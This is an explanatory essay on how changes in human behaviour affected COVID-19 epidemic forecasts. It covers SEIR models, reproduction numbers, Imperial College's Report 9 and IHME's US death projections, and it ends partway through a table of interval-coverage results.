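# Epidemic Forecasting and Changing Behaviour in COVID-19, and What It Implies for Forecasting AI

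## How epidemic models work and where behaviour enters them

Epidemic forecasting estimates how many people an infectious disease will infect, put in hospital or kill, and when. Modellers had worked on influenza, dengue and Ebola for years before COVID-19, mostly out of public view. In 2020, governments closed schools and workplaces partly because of model results, and many published numbers ended up far from what happened. Bad data and wrong guesses about the virus caused some of these errors. Others arose because people and governments changed what they did during the epidemic, sometimes in response to the numbers themselves. People who forecast AI face a similar difficulty, since developers, customers and governments also react to what they see coming. Whether the comparison is a good one depends on how behaviour affects an epidemic, which is fairly easy to see in the standard models.

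### The SEIR model

Epidemic modelling usually starts with the SEIR model, in which a population of N people moves through four states: susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed. Four equations, written here in the notation of *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models*, give the rate at which the number of people in each state changes.

- dS/dt = −βSI/N. Susceptible people leave their group as they catch the infection. I/N is the chance that a randomly chosen contact is infectious, and β (the transmission rate) sets how fast such meetings turn into infections.
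- dE/dt = βSI/N − κE. The newly infected enter the exposed group, where they carry the virus but cannot yet pass it on. They stay there for 1/κ days on average.
- dI/dt = κE − γI. They then become infectious, for 1/γ days on average.
- dR/dt = γI. After that they recover or die, and in either case they play no further part in transmission.

New infections occur at a rate proportional to SI. More infectious people cause more infections, so the epidemic grows exponentially at first and slows only as susceptible people become scarce. This basic model assumes that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else and that the rates never change, as *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics* explains. A constant β means that people keep meeting at the same rate and taking the same precautions, however many people around them are ill.

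### What goes into R0 and Rt

The single number that most people remember from 2020 is the basic reproduction number, R0. SPI-M-O, the group of modellers that advised the British government, defined it in its *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) as the average number of secondary infections that one infected person produces "in an otherwise entirely susceptible population". In the SEIR model R0 equals β/γ, and β is itself a product, so that

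R0 = c × p × D

where c is the number of contacts a person has per day, p the chance that a contact with an infectious person leads to infection, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. The virus largely determines D. People determine c. They share p between them: it depends on how much virus an infected person sheds, and also on masks, open windows and hand washing.

R0 already reflects how people ordinarily behaved in the place and period where it was estimated. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) argue in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that it is not a biological constant, and measles is their best example. The usual textbook range for measles, 12 to 18, rests on American data from 1912–1928 and English and Welsh data from 1944–1979. A 2017 review found feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3. Much of that spread reflects differences in how people live and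 mix, and some reflects modellers' choices, since almost nobody measures R0 directly.

Once an epidemic is under way the more useful quantity is the effective reproduction number, Rt, the same average at time t, given the immunity and behaviour of that moment. As a rough rule:

Rt = R0 × (share of people still susceptible) × (transmission per meeting of the groups, relative to normal)

Changes in contacts or precautions show up in the last factor. The epidemic grows when Rt is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. An Rt of 2 means that each case leads to two more, but how soon that happens depends on the length of a generation, the time from one person's infection to the infections that person causes.

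### An example with R0 = 2.4

Suppose R0 is 2.4 and nobody changes their behaviour. The epidemic stops growing when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/2.4, or 42%, because each infectious person then infects one other on average. The herd immunity threshold is therefore 1 − 1/2.4, or 58% of the population.

The epidemic does not end there. At the threshold a great many people are infectious, and they go on infecting others, only at a declining rate. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* has a neat derivation of where it does end. Let A be the share of the population that the epidemic eventually infects. Each of those people transmits the virus R0 times on average, so the average member of the population is on the receiving end R0 × A times. If the transmissions fall at random, the chance of receiving none is e^(−R0·A),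 and that chance is also the share of people who escape. Therefore

A = 1 − e^(−R0·A)

For R0 = 2.4 the solution is about 0.88. The epidemic overshoots its own threshold by some 30% of the population, close to the largest overshoot that the simplest model permits at any R0. (Imperial College's more detailed simulation of individuals, in *Report 9* (2020), gave 81% for Britain and the United States at the same R0, on the condition that neither governments nor individuals reacted.)

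If people cut their contacts by 60% while everyone is still susceptible, Rt becomes 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96, and infections begin to fall with almost nobody immune. The cut that just stops growth is 58%, the same as the immunity threshold, because a missing contact and an immune contact reduce Rt equally. However, the effect of missing contacts lasts only until people resume them. Holmdahl and Buckee (2020) point out in *Wrong but Useful* that an epidemic can die away either because it runs out of susceptible people or because something slows transmission, and that slowing transmission leaves the number of people at risk unchanged. If contacts return to normal in the example, Rt returns to nearly 2.4.

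Contacts in Britain actually fell by more than the hypothetical 60%. Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19*, surveyed 1,356 adults between 24 and 27 March 2020, just after the government announced the first lockdown. Respondents reported an average of 2.8 contacts a day, 74% fewer than the 10.8 reported in a survey from before the pandemic. Assuming that infectiousness and its duration had not changed, the team calculated that the reproduction number had fallen from 2.6 to 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.89. The team inferred this fall from contacts and did not observe transmission. The survey also left out children, whose contacts the team filled in from the older data. People had started keeping their distance several days before the announcement, so the lockdown order cannot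 explain the whole drop in contacts. Still, the whole confidence interval is below 1, and under the study's assumptions behaviour alone brought the reproduction number down that far.

### Why small changes in behaviour matter so much

The swings are usually smaller than that, but they still matter because the number of new infections is multiplied by Rt every generation, so small differences compound. The table starts from 1,000 infections a day and leaves out the slow build-up of immunity.

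| Rt | Transmission compared with Rt = 1.3 | Daily infections after eight generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | same | about 8,160 |
| 1.1 | 15% lower | about 2,140 |
| 1.0 | 23% lower | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 31% lower | about 430 |

With a reproduction number of 1.3, daily infections multiply by about 8.2 over eight generations of transmission. If people's caution cuts that number by 31%, to 0.9, daily infections instead fall to 0.43 times their starting level. A forecaster who knew everything about the virus but missed this change in behaviour would overestimate daily infections about 19-fold and predict growth instead of decline.

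Errors about biology compound as fast as errors about behaviour, and in January 2020 they were easy to make. Imperial College London's *Report 3*, on the transmissibility of COVID-19 (2020), estimated that each case in Wuhan infected 2.6 people, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 3.5. Across that range, the cut in transmission needed to stop the epidemic ran from 33% to 71%. Such estimates improve with data, at least until a new variant arrives, but contact rates keep changing. They can halve within a week and recover over a month, and Holmdahl and Buckee listed them among the main limits on predicting the pandemic. The argument that behaviour is the dominant source of error rests on this instability more than on the equations.

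In the simple model, an epidemic's early growth predicts its final size, because faster growth (for a given generation length) means a higher R0, and a higher R0 means a larger A. Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz (2019) showed before COVID-19, in *Systematic biases in disease forecasting*, that this relationship becomes weak once people respond to the disease, and they warned against basing predictions of final size on early growth.

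Forecasters had little time to act on the warning. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, who led one of the main American forecasting groups, wrote in *Epidemic tracking and forecasting* (2021) that human adaptation had played a secondary role, "if any role at all", in nearly ten years of government-organised exercises. The studies behind Britain's influenza plans similarly did not account for widespread changes in behaviour beyond the interventions they modelled explicitly, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

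Statistical models, as Holmdahl and Buckee describe them, fit a curve to past cases or deaths and extend it without representing how the virus spreads, so they have no contact rate. Behaviour enters them only through the data. The curve reflects what people were doing when the data came in, or what people in another country were doing if the modeller borrowed that country's curve. These models can forecast well for a week or a few weeks ahead, but over longer periods the modeller has no parameter to adjust when people change their behaviour.

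### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Next month's contact rate is unknown, and how a modeller handles it determines whether the model produces a forecast or a projection. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as an unconditional statement of what will happen, and a projection as a conditional statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held. Those assumptions, such as a vaccination rate or a level of restrictions, make up the scenario.

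Forecasters also make assumptions about behaviour, as Runge and colleagues acknowledge, but they have to include their uncertainty about those assumptions in the probabilities they state. If schools may or may not close, the prediction interval should be wide enough to cover both outcomes. A forecaster who assumes that contacts will stay at today's level is still responsible for the error if people change their behaviour.

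The meaning of "projection" varies between documents, and this has caused confusion. Some use it for what would happen if a set of assumptions held. The British advisory group uses it for what would happen if present conditions stayed the same, and uses "scenario" for what would happen if they changed. Marc Baguelin, a modeller at Imperial College, explained this usage at a workshop, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*.

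Researchers judge forecasts by comparing many of them with later data. They check the size of the errors and the coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated interval. Joel Hellewell, who forecast hospital admissions for the British government in 2020, recalls in *Is COVID-19 forecasting bad, or are you just projecting?* that his group's week-ahead predictions were often worse than assuming no change.

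A projection is harder to check than a forecast because its conditions almost never come true exactly. Hellewell suggests rerunning the same model with the conditions that did occur, such as the actual vaccine uptake and restrictions, and comparing the output with events. Ideally, any remaining error is then due to the model. But this requires measuring those conditions, and compliance with a lockdown is much harder to measure than vaccine uptake. The check also comes too late for the decision the projection was meant to inform. Hellewell adds that modellers seldom ran such checks before the pandemic because doing so did not help their careers, and that "we were projecting, not forecasting" can become a way of never being wrong. That complaint seems fair, because an unmet condition excuses a wrong projection only if someone eventually checks the model under the conditions that did occur.

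His example of swine flu shows why the distinction matters. In 2009 England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, gave a range of 3,100 to 65,000 possible British deaths. The eventual count was 457, and critics have cited the gap as a failed forecast. Hellewell found that the range came from multiplying several assumed infection rates by several assumed fatality rates, with no allowance for countermeasures. Just under 40% of the people at highest risk were then vaccinated, so the condition of no countermeasures did not hold. The assumed fatality rates were also too high, and only this error counts against the estimate.

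Scenarios can be judged on whether their assumptions were plausible, whether the set as a whole bracketed what happened, and whether they served their purpose, but assumptions can't be scored for accuracy. Runge and colleagues put purpose first, since scenarios meant to compare two vaccination policies need not include the most likely future. Runge and colleagues also describe how to turn scenarios into a forecast. If the scenarios together cover the important uncertainties and someone assigns a probability to each, the weighted combination is a forecast that anyone can score.

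### Two loops

People can respond to an epidemic, and they can respond to a published forecast of it. Writers on COVID-19 often run the two together.

Behavioural feedback is the response of people and governments to the epidemic itself. When infections or deaths rise, they cut contacts and transmission falls; when the danger recedes, contacts return. This would happen even if no forecasts were published, as long as people could see that their neighbours were ill. A forecast is reflexive when people respond to the forecast itself, so it must be published to have this effect. If a published forecast of a terrible peak leads people to stay at home, and the peak is lower than predicted as a result, the forecast is self-defeating.

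*A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (Record and Pershing, 2020) added each loop separately to a model without the exposed stage. In one version, the contact rate fell gradually as current infections rose. In the other, it responded to the predicted peak, which the model continuously recalculated from current conditions. Responding to current infections lowered the peak by about 8% compared with no response, and responding to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. Following the forecast also gave people more time to adjust. If they took about ten of the model's time units to do so, they still got most of the benefit, but they got almost none if they were following infections. Forecasts that overstated the peak lowered the actual peak further, and forecasts that understated it made the outcome worse.

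Record and Pershing chose their parameters for illustration, so the percentages mean little for COVID-19, and the asymmetry follows fairly directly from their assumption that a worse outlook always leads to fewer contacts. The exercise does show that the loops are separable and differ in their timing and effects.

A modeller can in principle include behavioural feedback in the equations by letting transmission respond to deaths, so a forecast that is wrong because it omitted this feedback contains an ordinary modelling error. For a reflexive forecast, which itself changes behaviour, the modeller would also have to predict how many people will read it, believe it and act on it.

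The loops are hard to tell apart in real data. Record and Pershing observe that the American and British governments took major national action only after Imperial College had released its projections and signs of the epidemic were widespread. Either loop would produce that sequence. To claim that a forecast proved wrong because it frightened people into changing their behaviour, one needs evidence that they were reacting to the forecast and would not have done much the same after a week of news from the hospitals.

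A storm does not weaken because people have gone indoors or because a forecast predicted it. *Epidemic forecasting is messier than weather forecasting*, a pre-pandemic article, lists human behaviour among the fundamental differences that make disease harder to forecast. The contrast holds for wind and rain but not for the number of people a flood drowns, which depends a good deal on who heard the warning and left. The deaths and hospital admissions that COVID-19 modellers had to predict are more like flood deaths in this respect.

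## Imperial College's Report 9 and the British change of policy in March 2020

On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London released *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9. It projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything about COVID-19. Within days the British government abandoned its policy of slowing the epidemic and set out to stop it. Deaths stayed far below 510,000, which makes Report 9 the best-known candidate for a COVID-19 projection that changed the outcome it projected.

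### How CovidSim worked

The numbers came from CovidSim, a simulation that Ferguson's group had adapted from an older one for planning against influenza. CovidSim tracks individuals, rather than the sizes of four groups as the SEIR equations do. It places simulated people in households according to census data and assigns them to schools and workplaces of realistic size at realistic distances. Infectious people can infect others at home, at school or work, or through random contacts in the community, which are more likely between people who live close together. In the simulation, about a third of transmission happened in each of the three settings, which matched surveys of how people mix.

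The modellers took a baseline R0 of 2.4 from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed an average generation length of 6.5 days. For each country, they started the simulated epidemic in early January and adjusted the number of initial infections until it reproduced the deaths recorded by 14 March.

Report 9 based its fatality rate on Chinese cases, adjusted to the ages of the British population. It estimated that 0.9% of infected people would die (95% credible interval 0.4% to 1.4%), ranging from 0.002% of children under ten to 9.3% of people aged 80 and over. It assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment, that 30% of those would need critical care, and that half of the critical care patients would die.

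Behaviour entered as a fixed assumption about each of five measures:

- Case isolation: 70% of households comply, and the person with symptoms cuts contacts outside the home by 75% for a week.
- Household quarantine: 50% comply. The whole household stays at home for two weeks, cuts its contacts in the community by 75% and doubles its contacts with each other.
- Distancing of people over 70: 75% comply, halving their contacts at work and cutting other outside contacts by 75%.
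- Distancing of the whole population: contacts at work fall by 25% and those in the wider community by 75%.
- Closure of all schools and three quarters of universities: contacts in the community rise by 25%, and families with students have 50% more contacts at home.

The last two have no separate compliance rate, so the stated changes already include the level of compliance the modellers expected. In some runs the simulated government reacted to the epidemic, closing schools when intensive care units filled up and reopening them when they emptied. But under a given rule, the simulated public took the same precautions however many people had died that week.

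### The reference case

Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". In that case, daily deaths would peak after about three months, and demand for critical care would reach more than 30 times the supply. The total excluded any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

Three numbers are enough to approximate the projected death total. Great Britain has about 65 million people. If 81% of them catch the virus, as the simulation projected for both countries, and 0.9% of those infected die, the result is about 475,000 deaths, close to the full simulation's result. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases the projected total only from 410,000 to 550,000. The uncertainty about the fatality rate matters more. Scaling the total by the ends of the rate's credible interval gives roughly 230,000 and 790,000 deaths.

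If one accepts the condition, the largest doubt about the number is medical. But the condition assumes that people would not change their behaviour on their own, and Ferguson and colleagues did not believe this. They wrote that significant spontaneous changes were highly likely even if governments ordered nothing.

### Mitigation and suppression

The rest of the report compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic, which lowers the peak in hospital demand, but leaves the reproduction number above 1, so immunity builds up in the population. Suppression pushes the reproduction number below 1 and has to keep it there until a vaccine is available, which the team thought could take 18 months or more.

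The table gives the projections for Great Britain at an R0 of 2.4. The mitigation measures last three months, or four for people over 70. The suppression runs cover two years, with case isolation and any household quarantine in force throughout. Distancing and any school closures start when weekly intensive care cases pass a threshold, and stop when they fall to a quarter of it. The ranges for the suppression runs come from varying this threshold from 60 to 400 cases. Britain could provide about 5,000 critical care beds in an emergency.

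| Policy | Deaths | Peak critical care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No measures, no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation: schools and universities closed | about 500,000 | about 160,000 |
| Mitigation: case isolation and household quarantine | 349,000 | 85,000 |
| Mitigation: the same, plus distancing of over-70s | about 258,000 | about 60,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine and general distancing | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
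| Suppression: isolation, general distancing and closed schools | 12,000–53,000 | 1,200–5,700 |
| Suppression: all four measures | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

Even the best mitigation strategy would need about twelve times as many beds as the country had, so the team called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time". They added that suppression was not at all certain to succeed in the long run. With all four measures, distancing would have to be in force more than two thirds of the time.

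Some of the mitigation results look perverse, because adding measures increased total deaths. Adding three months of general distancing to isolation and quarantine raised them from 349,000 to between 415,000 and 443,000, and adding school closures to the best mitigation package raised them by around 100,000. The extra measures prevented infections while they lasted, so fewer people were immune when they ended, and a large second wave followed. Rice and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, reran CovidSim with the data available in March 2020. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness at the University of Washington, they too found that some measures lowered the peak in intensive care but led to more deaths later, and that no strategy short of vaccination kept British deaths below 200,000.

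This result depends heavily on how people behave after the rules end. In the simulation, they immediately resume normal contact and keep it up while the second wave builds. If real people stayed wary, or became wary again as deaths rose, the second wave would be smaller and a short period of strict measures would look less futile.

### The suppression projections and the death count

Britain introduced almost all of the recommended measures within days, as van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, point out. The suppression rows are therefore the ones to hold against events, and they were too low. Marks, in *COVID-19 Milestone Series*, a commentary critical of the projections, gives a British count of 144,433 deaths, which corresponds to about November 2021. That is 3.7 times the highest figure in the table for all four measures.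 It also exceeds the most pessimistic suppression run in the whole report, 120,000 deaths at an R0 of 2.6 with schools open. The report's two years were not yet over, and Britain had been vaccinating for almost a year, which the projections did not allow for. (The count includes Northern Ireland and the report's figures do not, but that accounts for only about 3% of the population.)

The usual complaint about Report 9 is that it was far too gloomy. For the strategy that Britain actually adopted, it was too hopeful.

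It is harder to say how much of this gap counts against the model, because the government did not follow the rule in the simulation. In autumn 2020 its scientific advisers called for a short lockdown with increasing urgency, and ministers refused. A more transmissible variant then spread that winter. But part of the gap had nothing to do with behaviour. The simulated epidemic began too slowly, probably because the virus had been spreading in Britain for longer than the team thought.

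### How much depended on the effect of distancing

Report 9's tables gave a single number for each combination of settings, with no uncertainty interval. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, later provided the files needed to reproduce those tables. Reproducing the tables confirms that the code generates the published numbers, but it can't show how much the numbers would change under slightly different assumptions.

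Van Basshuysen and colleagues draw on a sensitivity analysis from February 2021 by computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań. The scientists started with the 940 input parameters in the released code. With advice from the Imperial team, they narrowed these to 60 and then to 19, and gave each of the 19 a plausible range. They then ran the simulation 3,000 times for each of two versions of the strategy that combines all four suppression measures.

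Report 9 had given 8,700 deaths for one version. The average across the runs was almost double that, and a few combinations of inputs gave five to six times as many. The relative spread in deaths was about three times the average relative spread in the inputs. In the other version, which had a higher R0 and looser thresholds, it was about twice the spread in the inputs.

Three parameters dominated. Together they accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in the first version and two thirds in the second:

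- the latent period, which is the time spent in the exposed state;
- the delay before people with symptoms isolate;
- the rate of contact in the community while distancing is in force.

The latent period mattered most only briefly, early in the epidemic. The other two describe what people do once rules are in place, and nobody could have measured them for Britain before then.

This is good evidence that the suppression projections were very sensitive to assumptions about behaviour. It doesn't show that behaviour mattered more than the virus, because the analysts held R0 fixed within each version. It also doesn't affect the projection of 510,000 deaths, because a run without distancing doesn't use a distancing parameter. Neither set of runs matched the recorded British deaths well, so uncertain parameters were not the only problem.

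### Three ways the report may have changed the epidemic

Van Basshuysen and colleagues propose that Report 9 influenced the epidemic through scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. They describe the influence on advice and policy as well documented, and the influence on individuals as more speculative.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch traced how the recommendations of SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, changed during March 2020. At first SAGE listed measures that might serve various goals, without recommending any of the goals. By 9 March it endorsed mitigation but left open which measures to use. On 18 March, two days after first discussing Report 9, it told the government that schools had to close at once. Birch suggests that the report's graph of demand for critical care beds against the number available may have shown some members for the first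 time how large the gap was.

The change in the advice is well documented, but the graph's role in it is a conjecture that van Basshuysen and colleagues call only possible. The government's page for *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020) also lists Report 9 as just one of four papers behind the consensus view that SAGE considered on 16 March.

The case for an influence on policy is stronger. The government reversed course immediately after the report came out, in the direction the report recommended. Ferguson and colleagues also wrote that their results had informed policymaking in Britain and elsewhere in the preceding weeks, so officials knew of the work before the public did. But according to the same passage, the team had reached its conclusion only in the last few days, after experience in Italy and Britain doubled the estimated demand for intensive care and the health service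 became more certain of how many beds it could add. News from Italian hospitals might well have pushed ministers the same way without any simulation. CovidSim used that news to produce a numerical forecast for Britain some weeks ahead, which probably brought the decision forward, though nobody can say by how much.

The evidence that the report influenced American policy is weaker. The magazine Reason says the projections "spooked" President Trump into issuing his coronavirus guidelines on 16 March. The report is dated the same day, so any influence must have come from results seen before then.

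Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that rules leave individuals a lot of choice. Under a rule that lets a household meet one other person, somebody can see a different friend every night or the same friend every time, and the virus spreads very differently in the two cases. People's choice depends on how dangerous they think the epidemic is, which depends partly on projections in the news. In many places, people also reduced their contacts before governments told them to.

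All of this is plausible, but van Basshuysen and colleagues concede that it is often unclear whether people were responding to model results or to the epidemic itself. They think it is enough for their argument that people sometimes respond to model results. That is surely true, but it leaves the size of the effect unknown.

They also suggest that Report 9 may later have had the opposite effect. Once many people believed it had been too pessimistic, the government may have found it easier to reject the advisers' call for a second lockdown that autumn. This is also conjecture, but if it is correct, the report contributed to more deaths in winter after helping to reduce them in spring.

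### Was it a self-defeating forecast?

Report 9 contained a set of projections, each conditional on a policy. Its projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that the government did nothing, so it is compatible with, say, 50,000 deaths in a country that acted. Van Basshuysen and colleagues therefore reject one sympathetic account of the gap between 510,000 and the actual death count, in which the report frightened the government into acting and the action made the report false. They think the report influenced the choice of policy, and so helped to determine which of the conditions came true, without making any of the projections false.

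This reply is correct for the reference case, which assumes no government measures and no spontaneous caution. Any response to the report, by anyone, means that this condition no longer holds, so publishing the report can't make the conditional projection false.

The policy scenarios do not have the same protection. Suppose that the report's publication led people to keep further apart under a given set of rules than the modellers had assumed. If the only condition is that the government introduces those rules, then the condition was met and publication made the projection too high, so the projection was self-defeating in the full sense. Adding the assumed behaviour to the condition (the rules are in force and contacts in the community fall by exactly 75%) avoids this conclusion, but such a condition will practically never be met, so the projection will never be tested. Whether a conditional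 projection can defeat itself therefore depends on whether its conditions fix the behaviour that its publication might change. For Report 9 the point is mostly theoretical, since its suppression projections were too low and extra caution would have produced the opposite error.

Another objection is Hellewell's general complaint that an unmet condition can excuse any error in a projection. It is especially strong here because Ferguson himself later said that 500,000 deaths was "never really going to happen", according to White, one of the four philosophers. Since no death count could contradict that figure, which was the one the world remembered, the actual count can't be evidence for it either.

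Many people also read the unmitigated scenario as a forecast. Healthcare Purchasing News, an American trade publication, reported in a headline that COVID-19 was predicted to infect 81% of the US population and cause 2.2 million deaths, and gave the condition for those figures only in the text below. Marks compared the death counts with the unmitigated projections and wrote that some might call the estimates "grossly inflated". He put the American and British counts at 32% and 24% of the projections, but his own figures give 35% and 28%. Others were more careful. The World Economic Forum (2020), for example, described the scenario as a worst case without interventions or changes in people's behaviour.

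Readers who took the reference case for a forecast had some excuse. Ferguson and colleagues used the word "predict" for it, and their graphs label it "Do nothing", which sounds like a choice open to a government. But the case also assumes that 65 million people will carry on as usual, which a government can't decide. The warning that the results "should not be interpreted as a forecast" appears on the page where the government republished the paper on 12 June 2020, but not on its original page for the paper, dated 16 March. A similar warning in an earlier paper, which Imperial College London (2020) had given advisers on 2 March, is labelled "Added for publication".

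White and her colleagues compare the modellers to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die within ten years unless he stops smoking. If the patient stops and lives, nobody calls the doctor incompetent. They suggest judging epidemic models partly by their effects on behaviour, but only afterwards, because a modeller who adjusted the numbers to frighten people would be deceiving them. The comparison is fair to the modellers' intentions, but the doctor's warning rests on records of thousands of people who kept smoking, so it can be checked without this patient. The modellers had no comparable records in March 2020, because COVID-19 had not yet run its course in any country while everybody behaved normally.

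Researchers could still test the reasoning behind the number. Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell (2025), in *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, argue that a projection becomes a forecast once its scenario occurs, and can then be scored like any other forecast. For the scenario that did not occur, Britain without a lockdown, they propose fitting a simple statistical model to data from just before the lockdown and extending the trend. If infections were already slowing, the assumption of unchanged behaviour had failed before the lockdown took effect. They say that the Imperial team never ran this check on its assumptions.

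The reference case had a more serious weakness when used to guide policy in March 2020. The benefit of a policy is the difference between what happens with it and what would happen without it. Even without orders, people would have become more cautious as deaths mounted, as Ferguson and colleagues expected, but none of their scenarios includes this. Ministers who compared suppression with 510,000 deaths were crediting the measures with everything that voluntary caution would have achieved anyway. The comparison with mitigation has the same flaw, because the simulated public does not become more cautious voluntarily there either. Suppression could still have been the right choice, since the demand for beds far exceeded the supply even in the best mitigation run, but readers could not tell from the report how much of the benefit depended on compulsion.

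## The University of Washington's death projections for the United States in spring 2020

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington included a response to the epidemic in its model, which Report 9's reference case had left out, and assumed the response would succeed. Its first forecast, released in the last week of March 2020, projected about 81,000 American deaths by August. The count had passed 125,000 by 1 July.

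The university's medical school, other hospital systems and state governments had asked IHME for the model so that they could prepare, Nautilus (2020) reported. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the team avoided SEIR models because it thought their assumption of random mixing did not account for changes in behaviour and so led to projections of millions of deaths.

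### A bell curve with lockdown built in

IHME modelled deaths directly. For each state it fitted an S-shaped curve to cumulative deaths per head:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here erf is the Gaussian error function, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The final death rate is p, the day on which deaths peak is β, and α sets how fast the curve climbs. Daily deaths are the slope of this curve:

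d(t) = (pα/√π) × e^(−α²(t − β)²)

This is a bell curve. Time enters only through (t − β)², so deaths ten days after the peak equal deaths ten days before it, and half of all deaths come after the peak. A modeller who fits the rise has also fixed the fall, without any data about it. (IHME blended several such curves for each state and then added up states with different peaks, so its national curve was only roughly symmetric.)

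An epidemic's rise and fall need not be symmetric, because the rise depends on transmission before people cut their contacts and the fall on transmission afterwards. In the earlier example with R0 = 2.4, infections multiply by 2.4 in each generation. To shrink at the same pace, they need an Rt of 1/2.4, or about 0.42, which takes an 83% cut in transmission while nearly everyone is still susceptible. If people only get Rt down to 0.9, infections take more than six generations to halve, having doubled in less than one. Using a symmetric curve therefore means making a strong assumption about behaviour, even though none of the curve's parameters is a contact rate.

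The model also included distancing explicitly. IHME counted the days from when a state's death rate passed 0.31 per million until the state had ordered at least three of four measures: closing schools, closing non-essential businesses, telling people to stay at home and restricting travel. Days with one or two measures counted in part. IHME used data from Wuhan, the only place whose first wave had finished, to estimate how a delay affected the height and timing of the curve. It assumed that states that had not yet acted would do so within a week, and that all states would keep the measures in force throughout.

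In April, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (IHME forecasting team, 2020) offered planners forecasts of the "most likely trajectory" for the coming weeks. But its estimates assumed that every location would adopt distancing measures within three weeks and keep them for the rest of the epidemic. That made them projections, but IHME presented them as forecasts, so it seems fair to score them as forecasts.

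### The published totals

IHME's first projection was 81,114 US deaths over four months, with a 95% interval of 38,242 to 162,106 (KQED, *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*). On 29 March the White House gave its own estimate of 100,000 to 200,000 deaths with containment, compared with about 2.2 million without it. *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (Shefrin, 2020) reports that Deborah Birx, a leading member of the White House coronavirus task force, said IHME's estimates were in line with the task force's and pointed people to IHME's website.

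In early April IHME's projected total fell to about 60,000. Anthony Fauci, another member of the task force, said around the same time that deaths might not exceed that number. In mid-April the projection moved between about 60,000 and 68,000, and the interval around the higher figure ran from 30,188 to 175,965. On 4 May IHME introduced a new model and raised the total to 134,475. The old forecast was untenable by then. Etzioni (2020) points out in *Giving Models and Modelers a Bad Name* that the official toll already exceeded 68,000 that day.

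The projected death total fell from 81,114 to 60,000 in April. The earlier figure already assumed distancing in every state, so the drop couldn't measure what distancing had achieved compared with doing nothing. KQED quotes Etzioni worrying that some people could take the drop as proof that lockdowns had averted a catastrophe.

The United States had more than 125,000 confirmed deaths by 1 July, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*, and 199,213 by 21 September. If deaths accumulated evenly between those dates, the count in early August was around 155,000. The March forecast was about half of that estimate, the April forecasts were about 40% of it, and the May forecast was about 13% below it. The estimate was just below the upper end of the March forecast's interval.

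The first forecast predicted the rise and peak in deaths well but got the decline wrong. Nautilus reported that the forecast peak was 2,271 deaths on 15 April, and Shefrin dates the actual peak to around 12 April. IHME defined the end of the wave as fewer than 10 deaths a day nationwide and expected this by early June, but the United States averaged nearly 1,000 deaths a day between 4 May and 1 July.

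### How much of the error was behaviour

States' reopening broke the forecasts' condition of sustained distancing, which may explain some of the deaths in June and July, but it came too late to explain the errors in the April forecasts. The White House was encouraging states to reopen from 1 May, and deaths trail infections by weeks. In Wuhan, daily deaths peaked 27 days after distancing began. Nearly everyone who died in April had caught the virus before any reopening, and the death count passed 60,000 before the month ended.

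Two explanations remain for the early failure. Americans may have reduced their contacts less than people in Wuhan did, or the curve may have had the wrong shape. Death counts alone can't distinguish between them, because a weaker lockdown produces the slow decline in deaths that a symmetric curve rules out.

Shefrin argues that IHME's April figures gave support to people who wanted to relax containment. If they did, the forecast was self-defeating, because it assumed that containment would continue and its optimism helped to undermine it. The evidence for this is thin. President Trump had suggested in March, before the first forecast could have had much influence, that the economy might reopen by Easter. IHME's director, Christopher Murray, also warned publicly on 12 April that reopening too soon would raise deaths. The forecast seems more likely to have given the White House an argument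 for the reopening it already wanted.

The jump to 134,475 in May doesn't measure the effect of reopening either, because IHME changed its method and how much distancing it expected at the same time.

### Tests of the intervals

In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) treated the model as a black box and compared its predictions of daily deaths in each state with the counts published by Johns Hopkins University. The table gives their results for predictions made one day ahead. If the model's 95% prediction intervals were accurate, the actual number of deaths would fall outside them in about 5% of states.

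| Day predicted | Version | Inside the interval | Actual deaths below it | Actual deaths above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | First | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | First | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | First | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | First | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 13 April | Revised | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| 17 April | Revised | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 May | New model | 45% | 47% | 8% |

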